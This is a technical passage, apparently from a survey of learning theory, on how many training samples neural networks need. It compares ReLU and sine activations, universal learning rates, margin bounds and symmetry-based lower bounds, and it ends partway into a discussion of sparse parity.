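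Finding a network within the limit of N_D parameters is computationally hard. Yu and colleagues show how to turn a type of logical formula with n variables and m clauses into m + 4n labelled points. A network with n + 8 parameters can memorize these points exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies the formula. An efficient algorithm that always stays within N_D parameters would therefore quickly determine whether such a formula can be satisfied, which would imply P = NP.

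Learning some distributions also takes exponentially many samples. The cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, all at least 1 apart, and the guessing argument shows that with random labels a learner needs about 2^n·(1 − 2ε − δ) samples. For n = 30 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 750 million. The printed corollary has an exponent of 2n, but its proof only supports n.

### A number of samples for an efficient algorithm

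Yu and colleagues define a second quantity, S_D, for an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Around each possible input x, draw a ball whose radius is the distance from x to the nearest input with the opposite label, divided by 3.1. S_D is the smallest number of these balls that covers all the data. Their algorithm reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ S_D · ln(S_D/δ)/ε

The balls with probability below ε/S_D have total probability less than ε, so it doesn't matter if the sample misses them. The sample misses any one of the other balls with probability at most e^(−εN/S_D), which is at most δ/S_D when N ≥ (S_D/ε) ln(S_D/δ). It therefore reaches all of those balls with probability at least 1 − δ.

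A training example in a ball then determines the label of the whole ball. If L is the distance from the centre to the nearest point with the opposite label, any two points in the ball are at most 0.65L apart, and every point with the opposite label is at least 0.67L from both. The algorithm surrounds each training example with flat boundaries, each close to halfway between it and an example of the other class, and builds a network with on the order of N²n parameters that reproduces these regions. Copying the label of the nearest training example gives the same guarantee without a network.

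For the two-interval distribution from the first section, two balls cover each interval, so S_D is 4. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 480 samples, compared with 106 for a learner that knows the labels change at a single cut-off. S_D can be much larger in higher dimensions. Its general upper limit for classes at least r apart is (⌊6.2n/r⌋ + 1)^n, or about 10^28 for ten inputs and r = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the algorithm did not match the test accuracy of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

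## The same distribution under two activation functions

Yu and colleagues use an example to show how strongly the activation function can affect both the width and the number of samples. Their distribution has n equally likely points on the diagonal of the n-dimensional cube. Point i, for i from 1 to n, has all its coordinates equal to i/n, and its label is +1 if i is odd and −1 if i is even. Neighbouring points are 1/√n apart, which satisfies the separation condition. The figures below use n = 1,000.

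### The width a ReLU network needs

Along the diagonal, the output of a ReLU network depends only on i. As with a single input, the output changes sign at most W + 1 times, while alternating labels on n points require n − 1 changes. A perfect network therefore has width at least n − 2. For n of at least 5, width n − 2 is enough if one unit faces left, as in the width-3 network from the section on shattering. For n = 1,000, the distribution therefore requires a ReLU network of width 998.

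Yu and colleagues prove only that the width must be at least n/2. Their lemma treats the sign of each straight piece as independent of the sign of the piece before it. But the graph is continuous, so neighbouring pieces have the same sign where they meet.

The same count limits the accuracy of narrower networks. If the output changes sign s times, it divides the points into s + 1 runs. In a run of q points the labels alternate but the prediction does not, so at most (q + 1)/2 predictions are right. Adding up the runs, with s at most W + 1, gives an accuracy of at most

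1/2 + (W + 2)/(2n)

No network of width 798 or less exceeds 90% for n = 1,000.

Asking for a margin raises the cost much further. If a network has confidence c, its outputs at three neighbouring points alternate in sign and are at least c in size, so F(i + 1) − 2F(i) + F(i − 1) is at least 4c in absolute value. A unit affects this quantity only at the points next to its bend. Since its constant b cannot exceed 1, a unit that bends at position i has a slope of at most 1/i per step. The network thus needs at least 4ci units for the bend at position i, and adding this up over the interior points gives

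W ≥ c · (2n(n − 1) − 4)

For n = 1,000 and c = 1, that is 1,997,996 units, compared with 998 if any positive margin will do.

### ReLU networks with few samples

For every width, some ReLU minimiser trained on N samples has accuracy at most 0.5 + 2N/n. Like the proof of the bound for every distribution, the proof merges hidden units that are on at the same training points, but it also uses the fact that all the inputs lie on a line.

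1. N sampled points have at most N − 1 gaps between them. A unit that switches on or off inside a gap can face left or right, and its output weight can be positive or negative. The units in each gap therefore form at most four groups.
2. Units that are on at every sampled point form two more groups, one for each sign. Units that are off at every sampled point contribute nothing there, so one can set their weights to zero without changing the training loss.
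3. Averaging the units within each group leaves the training loss unchanged and gives each group a single bend. The merged network has at most 4(N − 1) + 2 = 4N − 2 bends.
4. Putting 4N − 2 in place of W in the accuracy limit gives 0.5 + 2N/n.

The printed proof counts only 2N groups because it does not separate units by the sign of their output weight. Its lemma also assumes that each bend adds one correct point, when a bend can add only half a point on average. These two errors cancel, so the stated bound is correct.

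The bound shows that 200 samples are too few to guarantee 90% accuracy. The table compares this figure with others for the same distribution, using δ = 0.01 for bounds that need a failure probability.

| Statement for n = 1,000 and 90% accuracy | Samples |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic bound for every distribution: some minimiser is no better than 90% | up to 8 |
| Merging on a line: some minimiser is no better than 90% | up to 200 |
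| Random labels on the same points: every learner averages below 90% | up to about 1,600 |
| Copying the label of the nearest training example reaches 90% | about 2,300 |
| Worst-case bound for width 998 and 1,000 inputs | about 589,000 |
| Guarantee for all wide minimisers, without constants | 3.3 × 10^21 |

The logarithmic bound is log₂(W_0) − 1 with W_0 = 798. It allows for 2^N activation patterns on N points, but N points on a line have only 2N. Using the smaller count is enough to raise the bound from 8 to about 200.

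The merging argument still assumes the best case for the learner, in which all four bends in every gap are where they help, so each additional sample can add two correct points. A learner that memorises its sample and guesses elsewhere gains only half a correct point per sample at first. After 200 samples, its accuracy is about 59%, whereas the bound allows 90%.

Memorising is a slow way to learn this rule because samples repeat. After N draws, a share q ≈ e^(−N/n) of the points remains unseen, so it takes about n·ln(10) ≈ 2,300 draws to see 90% of them. Copying the label of the nearest sampled point hardly helps with the rest, because that point is usually adjacent and so has the opposite label. The copied label is right only when the distance is an even number of steps. The error is therefore about q/(1 + q²), or 9.9% after 2,300 draws. A ReLU network that outputs +1 and −1 at the training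 points and interpolates linearly between them makes the same predictions. If the labels were random, a coin flip on each unseen point would do better, reaching 10% error after about 1,600 draws.

The worst-case figure is so much larger because it is for a different distribution. A network with 1,000 inputs and width 998 can shatter at least 998,001 well-placed points, and the bound holds for some labelling of those points. The same network can shatter only 1,000 points if they lie on a line.

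The last row comes from the upper bound in the previous section. For this distribution the ratio W_0/c is at least 1,997,996 at every confidence, and the bound does not use the fact that only 1,000 different inputs exist.

### One sine unit

Now let the activation function be sin(πt), with the same limit of 1 on every parameter. The coordinates of point i add up to i, so the network

F(x) = sin(π(x_1 + … + x_n − 1/2))

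outputs +1 at every odd point and −1 at every even one. Its weights are 1 and its constant is −1/2. The distribution therefore has cost 1 at confidence 1, whatever n is.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a number of samples that barely depends on n is enough for every minimiser of width 2 or more to classify all n points correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

N ≥ 4 · ln(δ/2)/ln(0.5 + 1/n)

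For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, that is 31 samples. The argument shows that the training examples determine the frequency of every hidden unit.

1. No unit can contribute more than 1 to the margin on any example, and the network above shows that one unit can contribute exactly 1 on all of them at once. If some unit of a minimiser contributed less on even one training example, replacing it would lower the loss. Each unit must therefore output exactly +1 or −1 at every training point.
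2. At point i, a unit computes sin(π(ωi + b)), where ω is the average of its weights and lies between −1 and 1. The sine equals ±1 only if ωi + b is a whole number plus 1/2. For any two training points, ω times the distance between them, counted in steps, is then a whole number.
3. Suppose the sample contains points 3, 10, 25 and 41. The gap between the first two is 7 and the gap between the other two is 16, so 7ω and 16ω are whole numbers. Since 4·16 − 9·7 = 1, ω is itself a whole number. The same holds for any two gaps without a common factor.
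4. The only whole numbers available are −1, 0 and 1. A frequency of 0 would give the same output everywhere, which contradicts the opposite labels of points 3 and 10. Two gaps without a common factor cannot both be even, so the sample always contains such a pair.
5. With ω = ±1, the output changes sign at every step. If it is right at one point, it is right at all of them.
6. All W units now agree with the label everywhere, which gives a margin of W. The constant b_0 is at most 1 in size, so it cannot reverse the sign when W is at least 2.

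Yu and colleagues count the samples by dividing them into groups of four. In each group, the two gaps have no common factor with probability at least 0.5 − 1/n, and one successful group is enough. This ignores the gaps between points in different groups, but it is sufficient that no prime divides every gap in the sample. All N points leave the same remainder on division by 2 with probability 2^(−(N−1)), on division by 3 with probability about 3^(−(N−1)), and so on. For N = 8, these probabilities add up to 0.83%, so eight samples succeed with probability above 99%. Seven samples fall short of 99% because they all have the same label with probability 1/64, or 1.6%, and a constant network is then among the minimisers.

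With the sine activation, eight samples determine the labels of all 1,000 points. With ReLU, even 200 samples leave some minimiser with an accuracy of 90% or below. Switching to sine also lowers the general upper bound, but only to about 3.3 × 10^10 samples, ignoring constants. That bound cannot account for a few examples being enough to determine a frequency.

### Adding numbers modulo p

Huang and Li study a less artificial task, adding m digits modulo p. A sine network of width two can do it because the sum can be treated as an angle.

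1. The first unit gives digit r the weight 2πr/p. If S is the sum of the digits, the unit outputs sin(2πS/p), which is the same for S and S + p.
2. The second unit uses the same weights plus π/(2m). The m digits together add a quarter turn, so this unit outputs cos(2πS/p).
3. The score for answer q combines the two outputs with weights sin(2πq/p) and cos(2πq/p). By the addition formula, it equals cos(2π(S − q)/p), which is largest when q is the sum modulo p.

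If the units may have constants, a fixed quarter turn replaces the extra weight, and the same two units work for every m.

The lower bound for ReLU comes from counting bends, as it did for the alternating labels. If we change m zeros into ones one at a time, the correct answer goes up by one at each step and returns to 0 after p steps. Between most steps, the difference between the scores of two neighbouring answers has to change sign on a straight piece of the graph. With W hidden units there are at most W + 1 pieces, and each difference can change sign at most once per piece. Since there are p pairs of neighbouring answers, there are at most p(W + 1) such changes. This gives the minimum width of (m − p)/(p + 2) quoted in the first section.

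A ReLU network without bias terms in its hidden layer also cannot be right for both of two input lengths that differ modulo p. An input of seven ones and an input of eight ones, for example, differ only by a scale factor. Scaling the input scales all the scores equally, so the network gives the same answer to both.

Huang and Li bound the number of training samples with the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC-dimension for more than two classes. For either activation, on the order of Wp samples are enough for a network of width W, up to logarithmic factors. For sine networks of constant width, this is of order p. For ReLU networks wide enough to represent the rule, Wp is at least about m − p, so the bound grows as the sums get longer. With 1,000 decimal digits, Wp is 830 for ReLU and 20 for sine. These are bounds on how many samples are enough, so they do not prove that ReLU networks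 need more than sine networks.

Huang and Li also prove a lower bound of order p, which applies to learners that treat the p answers as interchangeable names. If someone renames the answers in the training set, such a learner makes the same predictions under the new names. Gradient descent and Adam both have this symmetry if the weights of the final layer start as independent draws from one distribution. Li and colleagues use rotations in the same way for fully connected networks.

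Suppose K of the p answers never occur in the training set. The learner cannot tell which missing answer belongs to which sum, so on those sums it is right with probability at most 1/K. Each sum modulo p is equally likely, so the expected error is at least (K − 1)/p. For p = 97, the average number of missing answers stays above 10.7 until the sample has about 213 examples, so the expected error stays above 10% until then.

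For very wide networks, Huang and Li prove guarantees that depend on the margin instead of the width. The error of a sine network with a large margin, trained on N examples, is at most of order p/√N, up to logarithmic factors. The ReLU bound has an additional factor of m^(1.5m + 2.5) · 6.34^m · √m, which is about 965,000 for m = 3. Huang and Li attribute this factor to their proof, and the ReLU networks in their experiments reached much larger margins at smaller widths.

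Those experiments trained pairs of networks with one hidden layer that differed only in the activation. The tasks included sums of two numbers modulo 307 and of four numbers modulo 53. Each run trained on a fixed dataset with the optimiser AdamW for up to 300,000 passes. Huang and Li averaged the results over three random seeds and tested on 10,000 new examples. At equal width and training data, the sine networks had higher test accuracy, and they reached any given accuracy with far fewer units. The difference in accuracy grew as the networks became narrower, until training began to fail. With plain stochastic gradient descent on sums of three numbers modulo 97, sine networks still did better, but they improved much more slowly than with AdamW.

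The width theorem cannot explain these differences. In all of these tasks, m is smaller than p, so (m − p)/(p + 2) is negative and the theorem allows any width. The advantage must come from the solutions that training finds, or from the cost of representing the rule on inputs that the theorem does not cover.

A further experiment trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers, then tested them on unseen lengths of up to 811 numbers. With 8,000 or more training examples, sine networks were perfect on the training lengths and almost perfect on much longer ones. ReLU networks had difficulty even with the training lengths and did no better than guessing on longer sums. One of the theorems does apply here, because the training lengths all differ modulo 97 and modulo 53, and the ReLU networks had no constant terms in the hidden layer.

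Huang and Li also trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add three numbers modulo 97, using between 4,000 and 24,000 of the 912,673 possible sequences. The transformer needed substantially fewer examples to reach high test accuracy with sine activation in its feed-forward part than with ReLU or the related function GELU.

### Why a cost of one does not guarantee few samples

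The alternating-label example needs only a small width and few samples, but a small width does not generally imply that few samples are enough. If there is no limit on the frequency, a single sine unit can produce any labelling of arbitrarily many points. *Deep Neural Networks with ReLU-Sine-Exponential Activations Break Curse of Dimensionality in Approximation* (2021) gives an explicit construction, which follows a lemma in a textbook by Anthony and Bartlett. The points are 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(k−1). Their labels are written in order as binary digits, with 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, followed by a final digit 1. If b is the binary fraction with these digits, then sin(2πbx) has the right sign at every point.

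For the labels +1, −1, +1 at the points 1, 2 and 4, the binary digits of b are 0, 1, 0, 1, so b is 5/16. The sine then has the angles 112.5°, 225° and 450°, and its values are 0.92, −0.71 and 1. Each doubling of x moves the binary point of bx one place to the right, so the next label's digit comes right after the point. The digits to the left of the point only add full turns.

*Structure of universal formulas* (Yarotsky, 2023) shows that far more general sets of points work. The points only need to be rationally independent, meaning that no combination of them with integer coefficients adds up to zero unless every coefficient is zero. By a theorem of Kronecker, some frequency then brings the angles at all the points as close as desired to any chosen combination of angles. A single sine unit with unlimited frequency therefore has infinite VC-dimension.

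If 1,000 points at 1, 2, 4, …, 2^999 are given random labels, a single sine unit with unlimited frequency can express every resulting distribution, so the required width is 1. The guessing argument does not depend on the class, so every learner still needs about 1,600 samples to bring its average error down to 10%. The sine unit's frequency encodes the labels and needs one binary digit for each, just as deep networks store labels in the digits of their weights.

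Limiting the frequency restores a finite VC-dimension. Yarotsky derives this from a general theorem on formulas built from elementary functions, which requires the argument of every sine to stay within a bounded interval. *Coresets for Data Discretization and Sine Wave Fitting* (2022) proves that the VC-dimension of sine waves with whole-number frequencies grows only logarithmically with the highest frequency.

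On the 1,000 alternating points, a single unit sin(π(ωi + b)) with ω and b between −1 and 1 has VC-dimension between 10 and 38. It can shatter the ten points 1, 2, 4, …, 512, and the limit on ω does not prevent this because frequencies that differ by 2 agree at all whole numbers. The sign at point i changes only where ωi + b is a whole number, which for all 1,000 points together gives about a million lines in the plane of ω and b. These lines divide the plane into fewer than 2^39 regions, and each region gives one labelling, so the unit cannot shatter more than 38 points.

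One sine unit cannot produce every pattern of signs on every set of points, even with unlimited frequency. Yarotsky's example is five equally spaced points with the signs +, +, +, −, +. At equally spaced points, the unit's values at the two neighbors of a point add up to a multiple of its value at that point, and the multiple is the same for every point. The first three signs require this multiple to be positive, but the last three require it to be negative. Yarotsky also proves that the values of a sum of W sine units at any 4W + 1 equally spaced points satisfy a fixed polynomial equation, so the sum cannot approximate arbitrary values there.

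The sine unit learns the alternating labels from eight examples because it can produce fewer than 2^39 of the 2^1000 possible labellings of the 1,000 points. ReLU networks of width 998 can produce all of them. Nearly all the information about the labels therefore comes from the choice of the sine unit, and Yu and colleagues already knew the labelling rule when they chose it.

Small changes to the class remove the advantage. If sin(t) replaces sin(πt), the limit on the weights lets the angle grow by at most one radian per step. The output of a single unit then changes sign at most about once every three steps, and its accuracy cannot exceed 66%. The number of coordinates also matters, because if the points were the numbers i/n with a single coordinate, a weight of at most 1 would allow only half a wave over the whole range.

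Huang and Li's sine networks start with less information, because the activation builds in only the periodicity of the rule. Training has to find a frequency that matches p. Yu and colleagues add that the choice of activation makes little difference for very simple distributions, and they draw no general conclusion about which is better.

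## Why particular distributions depart from the worst case

The hard distributions behind the worst-case bounds change with the sample size N. Someone collecting more data keeps drawing from the same distribution, and the error on that distribution can fall much faster than the bounds do.

If a distribution consists of 100 equally likely points with random labels, a learner that memorises its sample and guesses elsewhere has an expected error of ½ · 0.99^N after N samples, or about 0.002% after 1,000. The worst-case bound for a class of VC-dimension 100 is 1.8% at the same sample size, about 840 times as high, because it uses a different distribution, with 99 points of probability 0.001 each and one point with the remaining probability.

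### Three possible learning rates

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, asked how fast the expected error can fall on each fixed distribution if one learner has to handle every distribution that a class can classify perfectly. They proved that a class with at least three classifiers has one of three rates:

- The error falls exponentially, like e^(−cN).
- It falls like C/N.
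- It can fall arbitrarily slowly. For every learner and every rate, however slow, some distribution keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

The constants c and C may depend on the distribution, which is the difference from the classical theory.

Every finite class has an exponential rate. Suppose the class has H members, and let ε₀ be the smallest positive error that any of them has on the distribution. The probability that some member with a positive error fits all N examples is at most H(1 − ε₀)^N, so the error of a learner that returns any member that fits the data falls exponentially with N.

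For infinite classes, the rate depends on a game. In each round, an opponent names an input and then chooses its label, and some classifier in the class must agree with all the labels so far. If the opponent can keep both labels possible forever, the class has an infinite Littlestone tree, and no learner achieves an exponential rate on every distribution. With cut-offs on the real line, the opponent can do this by always naming a point between the highest −1 and the lowest +1, so the rate is 1/N. With cut-offs at whole numbers, the opponent can't, because only finitely many cut-offs remain after the first +1, and the rate is exponential.

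In a harder version of the game, the opponent names one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and every labelling of each group must be possible. If the opponent can continue forever, the rate is arbitrarily slow. This cannot happen when the class has finite VC-dimension, because such a class cannot shatter arbitrarily large groups.

A class with infinite VC-dimension can still be learned quickly. In an example by Bousquet and colleagues, the inputs are divided into groups of 1, 2, 3 and more points. Each classifier gives +1 to some selection of points within a single group and −1 to everything else. The class shatters arbitrarily large groups, but the first positive example identifies the group and leaves only finitely many classifiers, so the expected error falls exponentially with the number of examples.

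The networks in H_W(n) can express any cut-off along a line, and the class has a finite VC-dimension, so its best rate is 1/N. Storing each parameter in 32 bits makes the class finite and the rate exponential, but the exponential fall can start very late. With ten inputs and 1,000 units, the number of networks H can be up to 2^384,032, and the bound H(1 − ε₀)^N only drops below 1 after about 266,000/ε₀ samples. The lower bounds on samples concern the stretch before this eventual rate sets in.

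Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extended the theory to noisy labels, where learning is measured by the excess error over the lowest error in the class. They found four possible rates. The excess error still falls exponentially for finite classes, and at a rate arbitrarily close to exponential for infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree. For classes like H_W(n), it falls faster than 1/√N on every fixed distribution, while the worst case over distributions is of order 1/√N. For the remaining classes, it can fall arbitrarily slowly.

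### Fixed distributions that stay hard

For some classes, a single distribution keeps a learner's error nearly as high as the worst-case bound at infinitely many sample sizes. *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1998) proved this for threshold networks with n inputs and one hidden layer of width W. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which the expected error exceeds a value just below nW/(2N) for infinitely many sample sizes N. With ten inputs and 1,000 hidden units, that value is just below 5,000/N.

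The proof uses k separate line segments, each with its own cut-off. Inputs are uniform on the segments, labelled +1 below the cut-off and −1 above it. After N samples, the nearest examples on either side of a cut-off are about 2k/N of a segment apart. The learner cannot tell where in that gap the cut-off lies, so if the cut-offs are random, its average error is about k/(2N). A threshold network can place k = nW cut-offs. For an even number of inputs, a ReLU network can place the same number along the closed curve from the section on shattering, because each unit can switch at n freely chosen places on it.

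The cut-offs do not depend on N here, unlike the light points in the worst-case bounds. But a high average error at every N does not prove that any single choice of cut-offs stays hard, because a different small set of choices could account for most of the average at each N. Antos and Lugosi show that this can happen. In their example, the inputs are the positive whole numbers, i has probability proportional to 1/(i·log² i), and exactly one number, drawn from the same distribution, has the label +1. The average error is at least of order N^(−5/2) at every N. Yet for each fixed target, the error of a learner that answers −1 until it has seen the number labelled +1 falls exponentially with N. In the cut-off problem, the error that the proof counts is never more than about four times its average, so no small set of cut-offs can account for most of the average.

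At each cut-off, inputs with opposite labels come arbitrarily close together. The separation condition of Yu and colleagues excludes such distributions, and every distribution that meets it has an exponential rate. This is because finitely many of the balls that define S_D cover the data, and a nearest-neighbour rule needs only one example in a ball to label the whole ball correctly. If we assign each input to one ball that contains it, and p is the smallest positive probability that an input is assigned to a given ball, the expected error is at most (1 − p)^N.

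The two-interval distribution from the first section needs four balls, each containing 1/4 of the probability, so the expected error after N samples is at most 0.75^N. For 50 samples, this is less than one in a million. By contrast, if the inputs fill the whole interval and the cut-off is random, every learner has an average error of about 1% after 50 samples.

### Learners that only have to fit the data

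A learner that may return any classifier that fits the sample can learn much more slowly than the best learner. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found four possible rates for such learners: exponential, 1/N, log(N)/N and arbitrarily slow. The rate is exponential only for finite classes, and it is arbitrarily slow for every class with infinite VC dimension.

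Cut-offs at whole numbers show the difference between a learner that must return a member of the class and one that need not. Suppose that every input has the label −1. A learner that answers −1 everywhere until it sees a positive example makes no mistakes. A learner that must return a member of the class has to choose a cut-off, and it may choose the first whole number above the largest of the N inputs in the sample. Its error is then the probability that a new input exceeds all the earlier ones, which is of order 1/N for some distributions.

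Half-planes have the rate log(N)/N. If all examples lie on a circle and have the label −1, a half-plane can label the widest gap between neighbouring samples +1 and still fit every example. For 1,000 uniform samples, the widest gap covers 0.75% of the circle on average, while the average gap covers 0.1%. With two or more inputs, H_W(n) contains all half-planes and has a finite VC-dimension, so its rate is also log(N)/N.

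### Margins and low-dimensional data

The worst-case argument relies on a set of points that the class can label in every way, and such sets are small if the data have a margin. For half-spaces through the origin and inputs of length at most 1, the data have margin γ if some unit vector u satisfies y·(u·x) ≥ γ on every example.

Suppose a half-space can give m points every labelling with margin γ. For each labelling, adding up the m margin inequalities shows that the vector y_1·x_1 + … + y_m·x_m has length at least mγ. Averaged over random signs, the squared length of this vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most m, so some labelling gives a vector of length at most √m. Therefore mγ ≤ √m, so m is at most 1/γ². With a margin of 0.1, a half-space can label at most 100 points in every way, whether there are 784 inputs or a million. Without a margin, the limit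 is the number of inputs.

The same two inequalities show that few samples are enough. The perceptron algorithm starts with w = 0 and adds y·x to w whenever w mislabels an example. After M mistakes, u·w is at least Mγ and the length of w is at most √M, so the algorithm makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, however long it runs. If it goes through N examples and the learner keeps the vector from a randomly chosen step, the expected error is at most 1/(γ²N). With a margin of 0.1 and 2,000 samples, the expected error is at most 5%, regardless of the input dimension.

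Learning also takes fewer samples when the data occupy few dimensions. For ten inputs and classes 0.1 apart, the general limit on S_D is about 10^28 balls. If all the inputs lie on one straight line, at most 3.2 units of it are inside the cube, and 99 balls cover the data. The formula for S_D then gives about 18,000 samples for an error of 5% with 99% probability. The nearest-neighbour rule can be applied without knowing that the data lie on a line.

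### Random labels and a million-fold gap

Large networks can fit labels unrelated to the inputs, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) recounts the results. After Zhang's team replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, some networks still learned all of them. On the much larger ImageNet, the networks reached high but imperfect training accuracy on random labels. Networks of the same kind classify new images well when trained on the true labels. So neither the ability to fit arbitrary labels nor a perfect training score determines a network's error on new data.

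Several groups later found that test error can fall again as networks grow beyond the size needed to fit their training set, a pattern called double descent. Rohlfs compared twelve ImageNet classifiers on their training images and on a newly collected test set. Training accuracy ranged from 73% to 96%, and accuracy on the new images was 20 to 33 percentage points lower. The gap had no clear relation to the number of parameters. Part of it probably comes from repeated tuning on the original validation images, or from differences between the original and new images, since accuracy on the validation images was 12 to 14 points higher than on the new ones.

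Rohlfs also tabulates lower and upper bounds on the number of samples for VC-dimensions from ten to a million, and the upper bounds are about a million times the lower ones. For a VC-dimension of 1,000, the bounds are 1,250 and 1.26 billion. Most of that gap comes from the formulas. The table is meant to use an error of 5%, but the upper bounds match their formula only at 1%. Both formulas also allow for noisy labels, so they grow like 1/ε² as the error ε shrinks.

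| Bounds for a VC-dimension of 1,000 | Lower | Upper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Rohlfs prints them | 1,250 | 1.26 billion | about 1,000,000 |
| Same formulas, 5% in both | 1,250 | 39 million | about 31,000 |
| Noise-free labels, 5% in both | 3,700 | 450,000 | about 120 |

The last row uses Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' expected-error bound and Blumer and colleagues' bound for any classifier that fits the data. Rohlfs suggests that easy problems need sample sizes near the lower figure and hard ones near the upper figure. But the lower figure is a worst-case bound, so an easy distribution can need far fewer samples.

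The VC-dimension of a practical network is also hard to determine. Rohlfs argues that LeNet-5, a network for handwritten digits, must have a VC-dimension below 15,000 because it makes some training errors on 15,000 images. This does not follow, because training may miss a fit that exists, and because a class can fail to shatter one set of points while shattering another of the same size. For example, half-planes can shatter three points only if the points are not on one line. LeNet-5 reaches an error below 1% with 60,000 training images, while the upper-bound formula gives a number in the millions or billions.

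### When the size of the target sets the number of samples

A wide network can fit a sample in many ways, and training may find some of them much more often than others. A simplified learner shows why this can favour small networks. It draws every parameter of a network of width W at random from a grid of 2^B values that includes zero, and redraws them all until the network labels all N examples correctly. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues analysed learners of this kind in 2024. Suppose a network of width W_0 with parameters on the grid classifies the distribution perfectly.

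1. A draw computes the same function as the small network if W_0 units and the constant b_0 match it and the other W − W_0 units have output weight zero. If p is the probability of this, then p is at least 2^(−B·K), where K = W_0(n + 2) + 1 + W − W_0.
2. A network with error above ε labels all N examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εN).
3. Whatever the sample, at least a share p of all draws fits it. The learner therefore ends up with a network of error above ε with probability at most e^(−εN)/p.
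4. This is at most δ if N ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Each unnecessary unit adds only one parameter to K, because its other weights can take any value. For n = 10, W_0 = 10, W = 1,000 and B = 8, about 123,000 samples are enough for an error of 5% with 99% probability. Counting all 12,001 parameters of the wide network would raise this to 1.3 million samples. This learner is impractical because it needs far too many draws. The calculation therefore shows which fits are common among wide networks, but not how gradient descent reaches one.

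The experiments of Zhu and colleagues, in which the size of the target network set the number of samples, suggest that ordinary training can behave in a similar way. The permitted width of the trained networks was more than eight times the number of samples. The researchers didn't use weight decay or dropout, two common ways to restrain large networks, but they did use a validation set to choose the width and when to stop training. The total number of examples processed in training, counting repeats, grew slightly more slowly than the sample size.

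Other researchers have proved that for some target networks of this kind, gradient-based training needs a number of samples or steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs or the width. Zhu and colleagues say their own figures differ because they are averages over random targets, while these proofs concern the hardest target.

Counting the target's parameters works in this experiment because they are independent random numbers, and the target has no shorter description. The count is too high when the target has a regular pattern that the learner can use. For example, a ReLU network needs 998 units to represent the alternating labels, but a sine network can learn them from eight samples.

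### When one distribution is as hard as a whole family

Some learners have a symmetry that turns a worst-case bound into a bound for a single distribution. Andrew Ng used this idea in 2004 for learners that are symmetric under rotations. Fully connected networks have this symmetry when they train by gradient descent from Gaussian weights, even with momentum or weight decay. A learner with this symmetry has the same error on a task and on every rotated copy of it, so it can succeed on one only if it succeeds on all.

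Ng's labels come from a half-space. Rotating it gives all the half-spaces whose boundaries are the same distance from the origin, and learning these takes on the order of n samples in the worst case. A rotationally invariant learner therefore needs that many samples even if only one coordinate matters. Logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights is not rotationally invariant, because the penalty favours solutions that use few coordinates, and it needs far fewer samples.

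The hard distribution in this version still depends on the learner, because rotation changes the heavy and light points used in the usual worst-case argument. Li and colleagues replaced these points with Gaussian inputs, whose distribution stays the same under rotation. This gives the fixed task mentioned earlier, which needs on the order of n² samples. Its label is +1 if the sum of squares of the first m = n/2 coordinates is larger than that of the last m.

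1. Rotating the inputs leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the rotated tasks all have the same inputs and differ only in their labelling rules.
2. Some rotations turn the rule into the sign of u·(Rv), where u and v are the two halves of the input and R is any m-by-m rotation matrix. To see this for one pair of coordinates, replace a and b by (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The difference of squares a² − b² becomes 2ab.
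3. A rotation matrix R has m(m − 1)/2 free parameters. Li and colleagues show that one can therefore choose about (C/ε)^(m(m−1)/2) rules that all disagree with each other on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, where C is a constant.
4. Fix N training inputs and the learner's random choices. The labels can form at most 2^N sequences, so the learner can return at most 2^N classifiers. No classifier can have error at most ε on two of the chosen rules.
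5. Averaged over the chosen rules, the learner's probability of success is therefore at most 2^N divided by their number. To succeed half the time, it needs N to be of order m².
6. Because of the symmetry, the probability of success is the same for every rule. The average is therefore also the probability of success on the original task.

The bound applies at an error level that does not depend on n. It equals m(m − 1)/2 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. For 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour image, m(m − 1)/2 is about 1.2 million. A two-layer convolutional network can square the inputs, add up the squares within each half and compare the totals, which leaves it only a few numbers to learn, whatever n is. Li and colleagues also trained networks on real CIFAR-10 images, labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks consistently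 did better than fully connected ones.

The optimisers Adam and AdaGrad treat each coordinate separately, which breaks the symmetry under rotations but keeps a weaker symmetry under reordering of the coordinates. Li and colleagues therefore constructed a second task with n pixels in a ring, two of which are white. The label is −1 if the white pixels are neighbours and +1 if one pixel separates them.

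If a learner with the weaker symmetry has fewer than n/10 examples, fewer than a fifth of the pixels are ever white in training. Consider two test images with different labels, one with white pixels at i and i + 1 and the other with white pixels at i and i + 2. With probability at least 0.6, neither i + 1 nor i + 2 was white in any training example. Swapping these two pixels then turns one test image into the other without changing the training set. The learner must therefore treat the two images alike, so its expected error is at least 30%. With 1,000 pixels, 100 examples are too few for this learner, but nine are enough for a convolutional network to classify every image correctly with 99% probability.

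### When gradient training needs more than the VC bound

Bounds based on the VC-dimension assume that the learner can find a classifier that fits the data. Gradient descent can fail to find one, and then the VC-dimension underestimates the number of samples needed. The standard example is sparse parity, where each of n inputs is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is the product of an unknown subset of k inputs.

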